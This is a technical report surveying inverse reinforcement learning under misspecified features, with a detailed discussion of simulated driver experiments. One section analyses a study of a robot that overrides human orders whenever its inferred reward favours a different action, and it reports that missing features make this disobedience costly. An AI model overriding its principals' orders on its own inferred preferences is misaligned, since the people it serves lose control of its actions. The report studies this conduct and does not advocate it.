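diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. For small ρ this is nearly proportional to ρ. So someone who acts on a minor missing feature looks only slightly suboptimal.

### Correct features, several rewards

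If the learner has every relevant feature, ρ is zero and Theorem 1 gives much the same guarantee for close imitation as Abbeel and Ng's result. That guarantee covers only the environment of the demonstrations. At a new table, the robot must rely on the inferred weights, which can be wrong even though they fit the demonstrations.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a given behaviour. They assume a noisily rational person who looks ahead, and that the observer knows the person's policy, the discount factor and the effects of every action. With β in place of their own parameter, every reward that fits has the form

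r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may follow. The function v can be anything at all. A person may take an action for what it brings at once or for where it leads, and the behaviour reveals only the total. In a world with 5 states and 2 actions, a reward consists of 10 numbers, but the policy supplies only 5 independent probabilities, so 5 numbers remain free.

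Skalse and Abate show that even if the assumed link between reward and behaviour is exactly right, none of the standard versions of that link guarantees that the inferred reward will give the right optimal policies once the effects of actions or the discount factor change. Changing only the starting point does not cause this problem.

A second environment can remove the ambiguity. The two people at the first desk both took the detour nine times in ten, though one was indifferent to effort and the other averse to it. Their shared reward gap of 2.2 equals the effort weight minus three times the intrusion weight. At the second desk, where the detour takes one more unit of effort, the gap equals twice the effort weight minus three times the intrusion weight. Subtracting the first gap from the second gives the effort weight.

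Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the same reward is at work under two discount factors, or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, at most one reward, up to an added constant, fits the behaviour in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses "sufficiently different" as a condition on the rank of a matrix. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that a small number of environments is enough if an experimenter can design them without restrictions. Cao and colleagues warn that, in practice, the calculation can magnify small errors in the estimated behaviour unless the environments differ a lot.

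A second environment can resolve an ambiguity, and it can also expose a missing feature when no reward fits both environments. In the stand-in example, no single laptop weight fits both tables. However, a wrong assumption about how the person plans could produce the same contradiction.

### Features that never varied

Sometimes the model has the right feature, but nothing in training tested it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) study this in *Inverse Reward Design* for rewards that a designer writes by hand. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she hadn't considered, and drives through it because her reward doesn't penalise lava.

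Their remedy is to treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, in the context where she wrote it. Let θ̃ be her weights and φ̃ the average feature counts of a robot that optimises them on the training map. The method assumes that Alice tends to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

P(θ̃ | θ*) ∝ exp(β θ*·φ̃),

where β is now Alice's reliability as a designer. Bayes' rule turns this around:

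P(θ* = θ | θ̃) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θ·φ̃) / Z(θ).

P(θ) is the prior, and Z(θ) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever reward she writes, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(θ). If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the robot learns nothing about it from the zero Alice wrote for lava, so lava is an underspecified feature.

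Calculating Z takes a lot of compute because every term requires solving a planning problem. One shortcut is to run Bayesian IRL as if Alice had given β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃.

The robot still has to choose a plan while uncertain about the weights. If it maximises the average reward, it behaves as though the average weights were certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut crosses three lava cells, a detour has a reward of −2, and the robot draws lava weights of −5, 0 and 5 from its distribution. The average lava weight is zero, so the robot takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it maximise the reward under the worst of the sampled weights. The shortcut then scores −15, and the robot takes the detour. They found that picking the worst weights separately at each step was much more robust than picking them once for the whole route, because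 no single sample then has to give every terrain a low reward. The method also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which plan the robot chooses. Measuring features relative to their training averages worked best.

In the simulations, training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the cells in the test maps were lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. A second test measured every terrain feature with two sensors whose readings always matched in training, so training determined only the total weight on each pair of features. This is the stand-in problem with both features included in the model. When lava matched the target on one sensor and grass on the other, the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

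A harder version of the experiment gave the robot 50 raw sensor readings per cell and no lava feature. The method worked nearly as well as before when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of the readings. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear step between readings and features. The classifier version is also the closest to a case where a feature is missing, since no weights on the three categories can single out lava.

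*Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that its method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and that such a cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The experimenters supplied all the written rewards, so the results don't show how well the rule describes real designers' mistakes. In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot infers one true reward from all of them. This can help with a forgotten feature only if the feature varies in at least one of the environments.

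### A wrong link between reward and behaviour

The results so far assume that the learner knows how people turn rewards into actions. Two groups have studied what happens when it doesn't, and their findings give very different impressions.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards by how they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if they are reversed, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. A wrong β is harmless by this measure, as their earlier paper proved. But if the learner's assumptions about the discount factor or the effects of actions are even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

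For example, suppose a person can go from a start to a goal directly or through a halfway point. Adding 95 to the reward for reaching the halfway point and subtracting 100 from the reward for the next step doesn't change behaviour when the discount factor γ is 0.95, because 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. With γ = 0.90, the indirect route gains 5. If both changes are a thousand times larger, it gains 5,000, which outweighs everything else in the reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds a similar problem for people who discount the future in other ways.

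Wrong assumptions about the effects of actions cause similar problems. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, an agent on slippery ground who tries to go right ends up going right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives 5 for up-right and −1 for the other two, which also averages 1. Nobody could tell these rewards apart on slippery ground, but on dry ground the second gives −1 for every step to the right.

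Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, start with bad news of their own. When actions are continuous, then for any data set there is a demonstrator who differs from the assumed model as little as one likes and for whom the inferred weights are still badly wrong. They regard this demonstrator as contrived, because its behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. Under milder conditions they prove that the expected squared error in the weights is at most

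(2/c) · E[D(π*‖π̃)],

where π* is the person's real behaviour, π̃ is the model's prediction under the true weights, and D is the KL divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*: as a function of the weights, the log-probability of every action curves downwards at least at rate c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a weight rises can't become more attractive again as it rises further.

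Their experiments support the optimistic reading. They simulated people who overestimate their control or undervalue the future, and also recorded ten people's landings in Lunar Lander, a simple video game. As the assumed model approached the imitated human behaviour, the error in the inferred reward shrank without sudden jumps.

Skalse and Abate object that two sets of weights can be close together yet represent opposite preferences, if both preferences are very weak. They add that the theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. Hong and colleagues concede that they set ambiguity aside, and they describe a simple navigation task that violates log-concavity. However, Skalse and Abate's negative results require only a single pair of problematic rewards, which may be very unlikely in practice. The two sets of results are compatible, since a small modelling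 error often does little harm but is not guaranteed to be harmless.

Neither settles the case of wrong features. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness requires that the true reward and the learned one belong to the same set of candidates, and that the model can reproduce any behaviour it might observe. A missing feature violates the first condition and often the second. They point out that a smaller set of candidates might exclude the troublesome pairs. A short feature list could therefore protect a learner from a wrong discount factor, but only if the listed features can express the true reward, which is in doubt here.

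Hong and colleagues assume that the person and the model share the same reward parameters. Each of their experiments had only one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, and no feature was missing. They bound only the error in the inferred parameters. They explain that performance in a new environment cannot be bounded without knowledge of that environment, because some environments magnify small errors.

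One can force a missing feature into their framework by treating it as a quirk of behaviour. In the example of the person who cares only about body distance, the shared parameter would be the laptop weight, restricted to values between −2 and 2. Its true value is 0 and its fitted value is 1.42, so the squared error is 2.0. The theorem's bound on this error is about 37, which is uninformative because the squared difference between two weights in that range is at most 16. The bound also covers only the laptop weight, because the body weight is not a shared parameter.

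## Simulated drivers who break the model's assumptions

Theory leaves open how much a wrong feature harms a robot's performance in practice. Swamy and colleagues tested this by pairing their robot car with simulated human drivers. They wrote each driver's reward themselves, so they could change one feature or one planning habit at a time while keeping the robot's model fixed. They published the study at a conference in March 2019. Their later revision used a different traffic task, added a driver and reached a different conclusion about which kind of model performs best when data are plentiful.

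### A merge with a simulated driver

In the revised version, the robot car can merge in front of a human-driven car or let it pass and merge behind. The robot gets more reward for merging in front, and the driver slows down to make room.

The driver's reward is a weighted sum of five features. The first is a cost for being close to the other car, which follows a bell curve and peaks where the centres of the two cars coincide. Similar curves along the lane markings represent the wish to stay in the middle of the lane, and a steep penalty applies beyond the edges of the road. A fourth feature rewards forward progress. The fifth penalises harsh driving by

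exp(a − a_max) + exp(ω − ω_max),

where a is the acceleration, ω is the turning rate, and a_max and ω_max are limits beyond which the cost climbs quickly. The experimenters adjusted the weights by hand until the driving looked natural. The driver plans a short way ahead, five steps in the conference version, and knows the robot's plan in advance.

The Theory of Mind learner has the same five features and assumes the same way of planning, so with this original driver it only has to find the weights. Its prediction is the plan that earns the driver the most reward,

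u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(u_H, u_R),

where u_R is the robot's plan, u_H is the driver's plan and R_H is the driver's total reward. The formula has no β, so the predicted driver makes no random mistakes.

The black-box learner takes its prediction from a neural network instead. It comes in three variants, which use the same kind of network but different training data:

- The *off-policy* variant learns from recordings of the driver near a car that holds a constant speed.
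- In the *on-policy* variant, the robot drives with its current model, adds the driver's reactions to the data, refits the network and repeats. The aim is to cover the situations that the robot's own plans bring about, where a network that did well on recordings may fail.
- With *idealised exploration*, the robot plans with the true driver simulator, and the network learns from the reactions that this provokes. Nobody could do this with real people, because collecting the data already requires a perfect model of the driver.

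A fourth learner is *model-free*. It adjusts the robot's behaviour directly by trial and error, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, and never predicts what the driver will do.

With the original driver, the Theory of Mind robot merged in front even before it had any data on how the driver reacts to a robot, and its reward rose further with more data. Neither the off-policy nor the on-policy robot learned to merge in front. With idealised exploration, the black-box learner matched the Theory of Mind learner's reward but needed about ten times as much data. The model-free learner used several orders of magnitude more data and still fell far short of that reward. The pattern was the same without limits on how sharply the cars could accelerate and turn.

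### How one feature predicts a reaction nobody recorded

Both models started with the same data, from a driver who had no one to react to, and at first they made very similar predictions. The robots still behaved differently, because planning also depends on how the prediction would change if the robot's plan changed.

The robot improves its plan in small steps by following the slope of its own reward, R_R. This slope has two parts:

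dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(du_H/du_R).

The first part is the direct effect of changing the plan. The second is the effect that comes through the driver, and it depends on du_H/du_R, the predicted change in the driver's plan. In the Theory of Mind model, this reaction follows from the driver's reward by implicit differentiation:

du_H/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

The last factor measures how much the robot's plan changes the value to the driver of, for example, braking a little harder. Only one of the five features, closeness to the other car, depends on both plans, so this factor is proportional to the weight on that feature. If the weight isn't zero, the model predicts some reaction to the robot, even to manoeuvres that aren't in any recording.

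A network has to learn the driver's reaction from examples. The early data contained almost none, so the network's du_H/du_R was close to zero. It predicted that cutting in would not make the driver slow down, so the robot let the driver pass. On-policy training did not help, because the robot waited behind, recorded a driver who had no reason to brake, and refitted the network to those recordings. Such a model can be accurate in every situation the robot meets while the reward stays low, because the robot never tries the manoeuvre that would reveal the model's error.

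A plateau in a black-box robot's reward can come from missing exploration, even though it looks from the outside as if the network has reached the limit of what it can represent. The success of idealised exploration rules out such a limit here, since the same kind of network did well once it had the right recordings. More of the same driving data could not help this network, but different driving data could. The laptop model in the kitchen also could not improve with more choices from the same table, but in that case the reason was a wrong feature.

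Records of real traffic have a similar gap. *INTERACT* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, notes that driving data consists mostly of lane keeping and that interactive situations are rare. A planner trained to imitate this data learns mostly from moments when other drivers' reactions don't matter.

The Theory of Mind learner also benefited partly from luck, because its preparation left a nonzero weight on avoiding other cars even though the data contained no reactions that would have determined that weight. The revised paper says that with a different starting point, and recordings in which the robot had no influence, the Theory of Mind learner would have looked just like the off-policy and on-policy learners. Closeness to the other car would then have been an underspecified feature, and a robot that always waited might never have collected the data to determine that feature's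 weight.

### Eight altered drivers

The experimenters next changed the driver in eight ways but left the Theory of Mind model's features and planning rule as they were. Three of the changes concern what the driver cares about.

The *non-isotropic* driver has a stretched cost around the other car, longer than it is wide, and so minds a car ahead or behind more than an equally close car alongside. In the model, the cost depends only on the distance between the cars' centres, so this is a wrongly shaped feature. (The conference version describes the same shape but explains it by drivers being more comfortable with cars behind them than beside them, which would call for the opposite shape. The revision corrects this.)

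The driver with *bounded controls* has half the original limits on acceleration and turning. By the published formula, this is a milder error than it sounds, because

exp(a − a_max/2) = exp(a_max/2) · exp(a − a_max).

Halving the limits multiplies the acceleration and turning terms each by a constant. If the limits enter only through this formula, a larger weight on the feature can compensate for most of the change. It can compensate for all of it if the two limits are equal, since both terms share one weight.

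The *blind-spot-protective* driver dislikes having a car in the blind spot and may speed up or slow down to avoid it. The model has no feature for this preference, so this driver is the only clear case of a missing feature among the eight.

Four drivers break the model's assumptions about planning instead. The *obstructed view* driver cannot see cars outside a double cone with an angle of 45 degrees, whereas the model assumes the driver sees in every direction. The *lane-prediction* driver doesn't know the robot's plan and swerves out of a lane as soon as the robot turns slightly towards that lane. The *myopic* driver plans only one step ahead. The *panicking* driver has the halved limits and also stops abruptly whenever another car is less than two car lengths behind.

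The last driver, who appears only in the revision, is *aggressive* and wants to stay ahead of self-driving cars. The experimenters reversed the sign of the car-avoidance feature and moved its centre in front of the robot, so the driver earns reward by getting there. They designed this driver to make the Theory of Mind assumption dangerous. A negative weight could reproduce the reversed sign, but it would attract the predicted driver to the robot's own position, not to the space in front of it.

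The experimenters tested the models on each altered driver in two ways. First, they refitted the models to new data from the altered driver, which shows how well a model with wrong assumptions can adapt. Second, they applied models fitted to the original driver to the altered one without refitting, which shows how well what a model learned from one person carries over to another.

### Wrong predictions that earned more

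In the revised experiments, the Theory of Mind model started ahead of the black-box model with all the altered drivers. The black-box model caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even though the experimenters gave the black-box model data from idealised exploration where they could. One would expect the Theory of Mind model's early lead after refitting, because fitting a few weights takes little data. But one would also expect the black-box model to overtake it eventually, because a network can represent reactions that the five features cannot.

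The robot earned at least as much when it planned with the Theory of Mind model, even though that model's predictions also remained wrong, so poor predictions by the network do not explain the result. Swamy and colleagues trace it to the planner, which looks only a short way ahead and improves its plan by local adjustments. Merging in front of the aggressive driver lowers the robot's reward at first and raises it later, beyond the planning horizon. With accurate predictions, the planner accounts for the early loss but not the later gain, so the robot holds back. The Theory of Mind model overestimates how much the driver will slow down, which makes the early loss look small, so the robot merges and gets the later gain.

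In an invented example, merging in front earns the robot a true reward of 8 within the planning horizon and 40 over the whole drive, while waiting earns 10 and 30. With an accurate model, the robot waits, because 10 is more than 8. With the Theory of Mind model, it wrongly predicts that merging will earn 12 within the horizon, so it merges and earns 40 over the whole drive. If merging earned only 20 over the whole drive, the same wrong prediction would leave the robot with 20 instead of 30. If the planning horizon covered the whole drive, an accurate model would lead to the right choice in both cases.

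The robot's reward can therefore hide an error in the features. The Theory of Mind model inferred nearly the opposite of what the aggressive driver wanted, yet from the reward curves alone it would appear to be the best model of that driver. Comparing predicted with actual behaviour would expose the error. Repeating the test with a longer horizon would also help, because the model's advantage should shrink if it comes from one mistake offsetting another.

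A high reward also indicates good driving only if the reward is well defined. The revised paper says the aggressive merge was the right decision, at least according to the reward the experimenters had specified. That reward favoured cutting in on a driver who doesn't intend to yield, which an engineer working on real cars might well score as a failure.

With some altered drivers, the Theory of Mind robot earned the maximum reward from the start, so refitting could not increase it. These drivers were slower or less aggressive than the original, which made merging in front of them easier.

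### Meeting a new driver without refitting

In the transfer test, the Theory of Mind model generally did better than the black-box model. The myopic, panicking and control-limited drivers went more slowly than the original driver. With the Theory of Mind model's predictions, the robot still merged in front of them and earned even more reward than it had with the original driver. The black-box model received inputs unlike its training data and predicted badly, so the robot planned badly. The Theory of Mind model also did better with the aggressive driver and the one with the obstructed view. The blind-spot-protective and lane-prediction drivers behaved so much like the original that both models performed as well as before.

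The robot's success with the slow drivers is weaker support for the inferred reward than it may seem, because a robot that always merged in front, with no model of the driver, would also have done well with them. Testing whether the predictions transferred requires measuring their accuracy directly.

*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) used recordings of real traffic to compare a neural network with an IRL model whose features covered speed, following distance, smoothness, closeness to other cars and short-term goals. Both models received the route each car would follow. When training and test data came from the same exit of a roundabout, the average error in predicted position was 0.53 metres for the network and 0.72 for the IRL model. When the test included exits absent from the training data, the network's error rose to 2.96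 metres and the IRL model's only to 0.80. On new maps, after training on all exits, the network's error rose from 0.37 to 1.69 metres and the IRL model's from 0.82 to 1.06.

So the IRL model can transfer better than the network even when its features are imperfect. Considerations such as avoiding collisions and stopping at stop signs apply at any exit, while the network sometimes predicted that cars would turn sharply towards the exit it was trained on. Sun and colleagues expect their features to be inaccurate and incomplete, and they saw the IRL model predict some unnatural movements. They attribute these either to missing features or to an optimiser stuck in a poor solution, but do not determine which. They also did not test whether a robot would drive better with either model.

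### What the conference version found

Swamy and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that with enough interaction data, "black box approaches eventually dominate." The revised experiments did not show this, but the robot had different tasks in the two versions, and the conference results are more mixed than the abstract suggests.

In the conference version, the robot starts behind the human driver, and its reward puts ten times as much weight on forward progress as the driver's does. Its best plan is to move slightly out of the centre of the lane and press the driver into making space. This version has no idealised exploration and mainly compares Theory of Mind with on-policy black-box learning. With the original driver, the on-policy learner came close to the Theory of Mind learner but needed about a hundred times as much data. The table shows the results after refitting to each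 altered driver.

| Altered driver | Assumption that fails | Result in the conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-isotropic | Shape of a feature | Black box overtakes after about 900 samples |
| Bounded controls | Limits inside a feature | Both earn less, Theory of Mind stays ahead |
| Blind-spot-protective | Missing feature | Theory of Mind stays ahead |
| Obstructed view | All-round vision | Theory of Mind stays ahead |
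| Lane prediction | Knowledge of the robot's plan | Theory of Mind stays ahead |
| Myopic | Length of planning | Black box overtakes after about 500 samples |
| Panicking | Planning towards a reward | Black box does far better |
| Aggressive | What the driver seeks | Not tested |

The black-box model therefore outperformed the Theory of Mind model with three of the seven drivers. With the myopic driver, the Theory of Mind robot learned to change lanes after about 250 samples, while the black-box robot was still hitting the other car. By 2,500 samples, the black-box robot had learned that it could stay mostly in its lane and force the other car aside. The Theory of Mind robot still changed lanes because its model could not represent a driver who looks only one step ahead. With the panicking driver, the Theory of Mind robot barely got past the stationary car, while the black-box robot changed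 lanes and passed at full speed.

The myopic and panicking drivers also made the Theory of Mind model appear to perform well in the merging task. A slow driver is easier to merge in front of but is an obstacle to a robot coming up from behind. The same error in the driver model therefore did little harm in merging but a lot in the other task.

The starting position probably also explains why on-policy learning worked in one version and failed in the other. A robot that starts behind another car and has a strong incentive to move forward will soon provoke strong reactions, even if its model is useless. With no data, both kinds of robot drove into the myopic driver's car. In the merging task, a robot with a poor model waits and learns nothing. The revision mentions a robot that starts behind a person and accelerates to move that person out of the way as a case where random predictions would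 be as useful as accurate ones.

The one missing feature made almost no difference in the conference version, but this is weak evidence that missing features are harmless, because a feature that hardly varies during a test cannot cause much error in that test, whether or not the model includes it. The experimenters explain that a robot passing from behind was almost never in the driver's blind spot, so the driver's dislike of having it there rarely affected anything. They give a similar reason for the lane-prediction driver, who had nothing to react to because the cars started in the same lane.

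In the conference version's transfer test, the Theory of Mind model did better with all seven altered drivers, including the panicking driver. But a black-box model was far better with that driver once it was refitted. An engineer might therefore prefer the Theory of Mind model if they can't collect data on a new driver, and the black-box model if they can collect plenty.

The two versions differ less in their general conclusions than in their results. In the revision, the experimenters still expect black-box models to perform better on average, given enough data from the right situations, and they attribute their own result to the short planning horizon. They also warn that in another environment, wrong assumptions could combine especially badly with a short horizon. They describe the study as a few data points based on hypothetical human behaviour, from one driving task and one Theory of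 Mind model. The study involved no real people, whereas similar driver models have been tested on highway recordings.

### Accurate predictions and useful ones

Reinforcement-learning researchers have also found this gap between predicting well and acting well, which they call *objective mismatch*. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as a disconnect between the probability a model assigns to the observed data and the reward a planner obtains using the model. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey the proposed remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and report that a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions it leads to.

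Driving simulations based on recorded traffic offer a stricter test, because an experimenter can give the planner perfect predictions. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2025) tests several planners this way, including DTPP, which evaluates its candidate plans with a cost function learned through IRL. On 80 difficult scenes, DTPP scored 37 out of 100 with its own predictions, 25 with perfect ones and 22 with none. In one scene from a different set, it hit a pedestrian when given perfect predictions but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate ones.

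One possible explanation is that the cost function had adapted to the errors in the predictions it learned from, much as the Theory of Mind model's errors suited a short horizon. Distelzweig and colleagues do not blame any single component, but they suspect that the planners mainly lack good candidate plans to choose from. When they gave a simple rule-based planner a wider choice, its score on the difficult scenes rose from 42 to 64. With perfect predictions, DTPP did have fewer collisions on those scenes, even though its overall score fell.

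How much accurate prediction helps also depends on the planner. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) tested several prediction models with two planners on 50 interactive scenes, in which the other road users replayed their recorded movements. With the first planner, which uses only the most likely future for each road user, a crude predictor that extends everyone's current motion scored 0.70 out of 1, as high as any of the neural networks. Perfect predictions scored 0.75. With the second planner, which prepares for several possible futures at once, the crude predictor scored 0.75, the networks between 0.79 and 0.85, and perfect predictions 0.88. With only 50 scenes, a single collision changes the collision rate by two percentage points, so the differences among the networks may be due to chance. But an engineer who had tried only the first planner could easily have concluded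 that better models of people are not worth building.

Better prediction sometimes leads directly to better driving. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined what driving networks represent internally about nearby vehicles. The networks often failed to anticipate a vehicle on a near-collision course. When the researchers restored this ability, the networks planned better paths and actively avoided the vehicle. Removing all other vehicles from the road made the driving worse, although an empty road should be easier. The networks apparently depended on traffic being present in ways that had little to do with avoiding it, and a driving score from ordinary traffic would not have revealed this.

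## Simulations that remove or add features

Swamy and colleagues changed the simulated driver and kept the model's features fixed. Other experiments change only the model's feature list, so any change in the result comes from the features.

### A robot that may override orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who gives a robot orders, some of them bad. Each round has 10 actions, each with its own values on 10 features. The person knows the true weights θ and orders one action according to the noisy choice rule. The robot doesn't know θ, so it fits weights to all the orders so far, including the latest, and takes the action that scores best under those weights, whether or not the person ordered it. The simulation draws θ once per run and new feature values every round, all independently from a standard normal distribution. The paper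 divides by β where this report multiplies, so its β of 2 is 0.5 here.

The simulations measure the robot's *obedience* and its *autonomy advantage*. Obedience is the probability that the robot carries out an order. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward it earns, on average, than a robot that always obeys. Only a robot that sometimes disobeys can have a positive advantage.

With the right features, the fitted weights approach θ. The robot eventually takes the best action in every round, so it obeys only optimal orders. It has more to gain when the person is more erratic, but it also takes longer to learn from them. A wrong β does not harm this robot because it only rescales the fitted weights.

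A robot with missing features overrides orders more often than it should, and its advantage can turn negative, meaning its owner would be better off with a robot that simply obeys. A robot with superfluous features obeys more than it would with the correct list, but its advantage is still positive. In the long run it reaches the best attainable reward, because its model is not misspecified.

The robot can lose about five of the ten features before obedience becomes the better policy. Because the features vary independently, a robot with k of them still learns their relative weights correctly, and in the long run it takes the action that is best on those k. That earns about 1.54 times the length of the part of θ that it can represent, which is typically √(k/10) of the full length. The person's own orders earn about 1.09 times the full length. The two are equal when k is about 5, so a robot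 that lacks two features still does better than an obedient one, but a robot that lacks six does worse. If the person is more careful, the robot can lose fewer features before obedience becomes better.

Superfluous features make the robot more obedient because they make its model too flexible. With many weights and few orders to fit, the model can make nearly any set of orders look optimal, including the person's mistakes, so the extra obedience is less reassuring than it sounds.

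### How a sensible order comes to look like a mistake

Milli and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing features with three actions, whose values on two features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the two feature weights add up to a positive number, and the first is best if they add up to a negative number. If they add up to zero, all three actions tie. The middle action is therefore never the single best choice, and Milli and colleagues call an order to take it *dominated*.

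Now suppose that the actions are three routes for the cup and that the person also cares about a third feature, distance from the body, which is 1 for the middle route and 0 for the others. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, the rewards of the first, middle and third routes are −1, 2 and 1. The person orders the middle route because it has the highest reward. A robot without the distance feature can explain this order only as a slip or as indifference among the three routes. If it has inferred from earlier orders that the weights on the other two features are positive, it overrides the person and takes the third route, which brings the cup closer to them.

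If each choice is plotted by its feature counts, only a choice at a corner of the region can be the single best one. Removing a feature flattens the region and leaves some of the corners inside it, so the choices at those corners can no longer be the single best.

### A ten-order trial

Milli and colleagues derived a test for missing features. They proved that a robot that fits its weights by maximum likelihood, with only a generous limit on the length of the weight vector, carries out the first order it receives unless that order is dominated. A robot that would often override the first order it receives therefore probably has the wrong features.

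In their version of the test, the robot always obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it fits weights to that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is clearly below one, the robot stays obedient for good. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimates. When features were missing, the robot earned more with the test than without it, and when none were missing, it did equally well either way.

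The test detects only large gaps, at least with ten actions. A robot with one feature can explain only two of the ten actions, those with the highest and lowest values of that feature. With two features, about 5.5 of the ten actions are undominated on average, and with three, about 8. With nine, all ten always are, so a robot missing one feature would always pass. Even a robot with four of the ten features can explain about 95% of the actions and would more likely than not pass the trial, although it would earn less than an obedient robot in the long run. The test should work better when the robot has many actions and few features, because more of the actions are then dominated. Bobu and colleagues instead use a low estimated β to limit what a robot learns from a correction that its features cannot explain.

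The simulation also leaves out the most damaging kind of error, in which one feature stands in for a missing feature that it correlates with. All features vary independently, so the missing ones act only as noise. The feature values also come from the same distribution throughout, so the robot never has to transfer what it learned to a new one.

### A building with the wrong features

The appendix of *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* tests wrong features by measuring how well a planner performs with them in a simulated building with eight zones. One agent, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow, and the other, the follower, runs the heating and cooling. The follower's reward penalises the squared temperature error in each zone and the squared effort of its controls. The largest weight, 30, is on the temperature error in a VIP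 office, which has no heating of its own.

The leader has to estimate these weights by IRL and uses them to predict how the follower will react if the insulation changes. The experimenters altered the leader's features in several ways and plotted learning curves of its return (the total reward it collects) as it kept adjusting the building. Returns are negative because they consist of costs, so higher is better. The ranges are one standard deviation over a few runs.

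| Leader's model of the follower | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 ± 0.9 |
| Cross-terms missing | −129.5 ± 2.3 to −128.4 ± 1.7 |
| Three largest temperature weights fixed at their true values | −141.4 ± 2.5 |
| Three little-used features fixed at wrong weights | −129.9 ± 1.9 |
| Two redundant features added | −131.8 ± 1.6 |
| Five redundant features added | −130.9 ± 1.0 |
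| Follower's reaction ignored | −153.2 |

In the test with missing cross-terms, the follower's true reward also depended on products of the temperature errors in two zones, while the leader's model had only the squares. This did not lower the leader's return. The result is weak evidence that missing features hardly matter, because the return may not be a good measure of the model. In the next row of the table, fixing the three largest weights at their true values lowered the return by about 12 points, even though those weights make up 80% of the total weight on temperature.

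The three largest weights are 30, 8 and 8. The little-used features in the following row have true weights of 8, 3 and 8. Only two zones have a weight of 8, so both tests fixed those two, and fixing them wrongly did almost no harm. The 12-point loss therefore most likely came from the VIP office, where the leader had exactly the right weight.

A leader that knew the follower's entire true reward did worse still, scoring between −171.4 and −155.8 in the cross-term test. The experimenters explain that the steep penalty for the VIP office makes the leader's gradients explode, which traps it in a poor solution. Their estimator ignores combinations of features that barely vary in the data, so it produces a flatter reward that is easier to optimise against. When they lowered the VIP weight to 20 or 10, the fully informed leader did much better. As with the aggressive driver in the merging task,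 a high return therefore does not show that the model is correct. Measuring how the missing cross-terms affected the inferred preferences would require comparing the preferences themselves.

### Whether to add more features

Milli and colleagues conclude that a designer should err on the side of including too many features. The theory of superfluous features supports this conclusion when data are plentiful. In the laptop example, even with only 100 choices, it would take about 26 superfluous features to do as much damage as leaving out body distance.

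People rarely give a robot 100 demonstrations, though, and the features on a long list seldom vary independently. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, tested how much more data extra features require, using a simulated arm with two joints. The arm's true cost function depended on the squared torque at each joint. Their method writes the conditions for an optimal movement as equations in the unknown weights, and adds observations of the movement until the equations have only one solution. With the two true features, this took 101 time steps on average. Adding the cubes and fourth powers of the same torques raised the average to 414, and the error in the weights rose from 0.0017 to 0.0032, which is still tiny. Counting equations and unknowns gives a minimum that rises only from 3 to 5 steps, so most of the increase probably arises because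 different powers of one torque rise and fall together and are hard to tell apart in noisy data.

A longer list of features can also create an ambiguity that more observation can't resolve. Jin and colleagues prove that if two different combinations of the listed features both make the movement optimal, their equations never single out one of them. If a relevant feature is missing, the equations tend to have no solution once the observations are long enough. Noise has the same effect, so the lack of a solution isn't a reliable sign of a missing feature, and in practice Jin and colleagues have to judge how nearly the equations hold.

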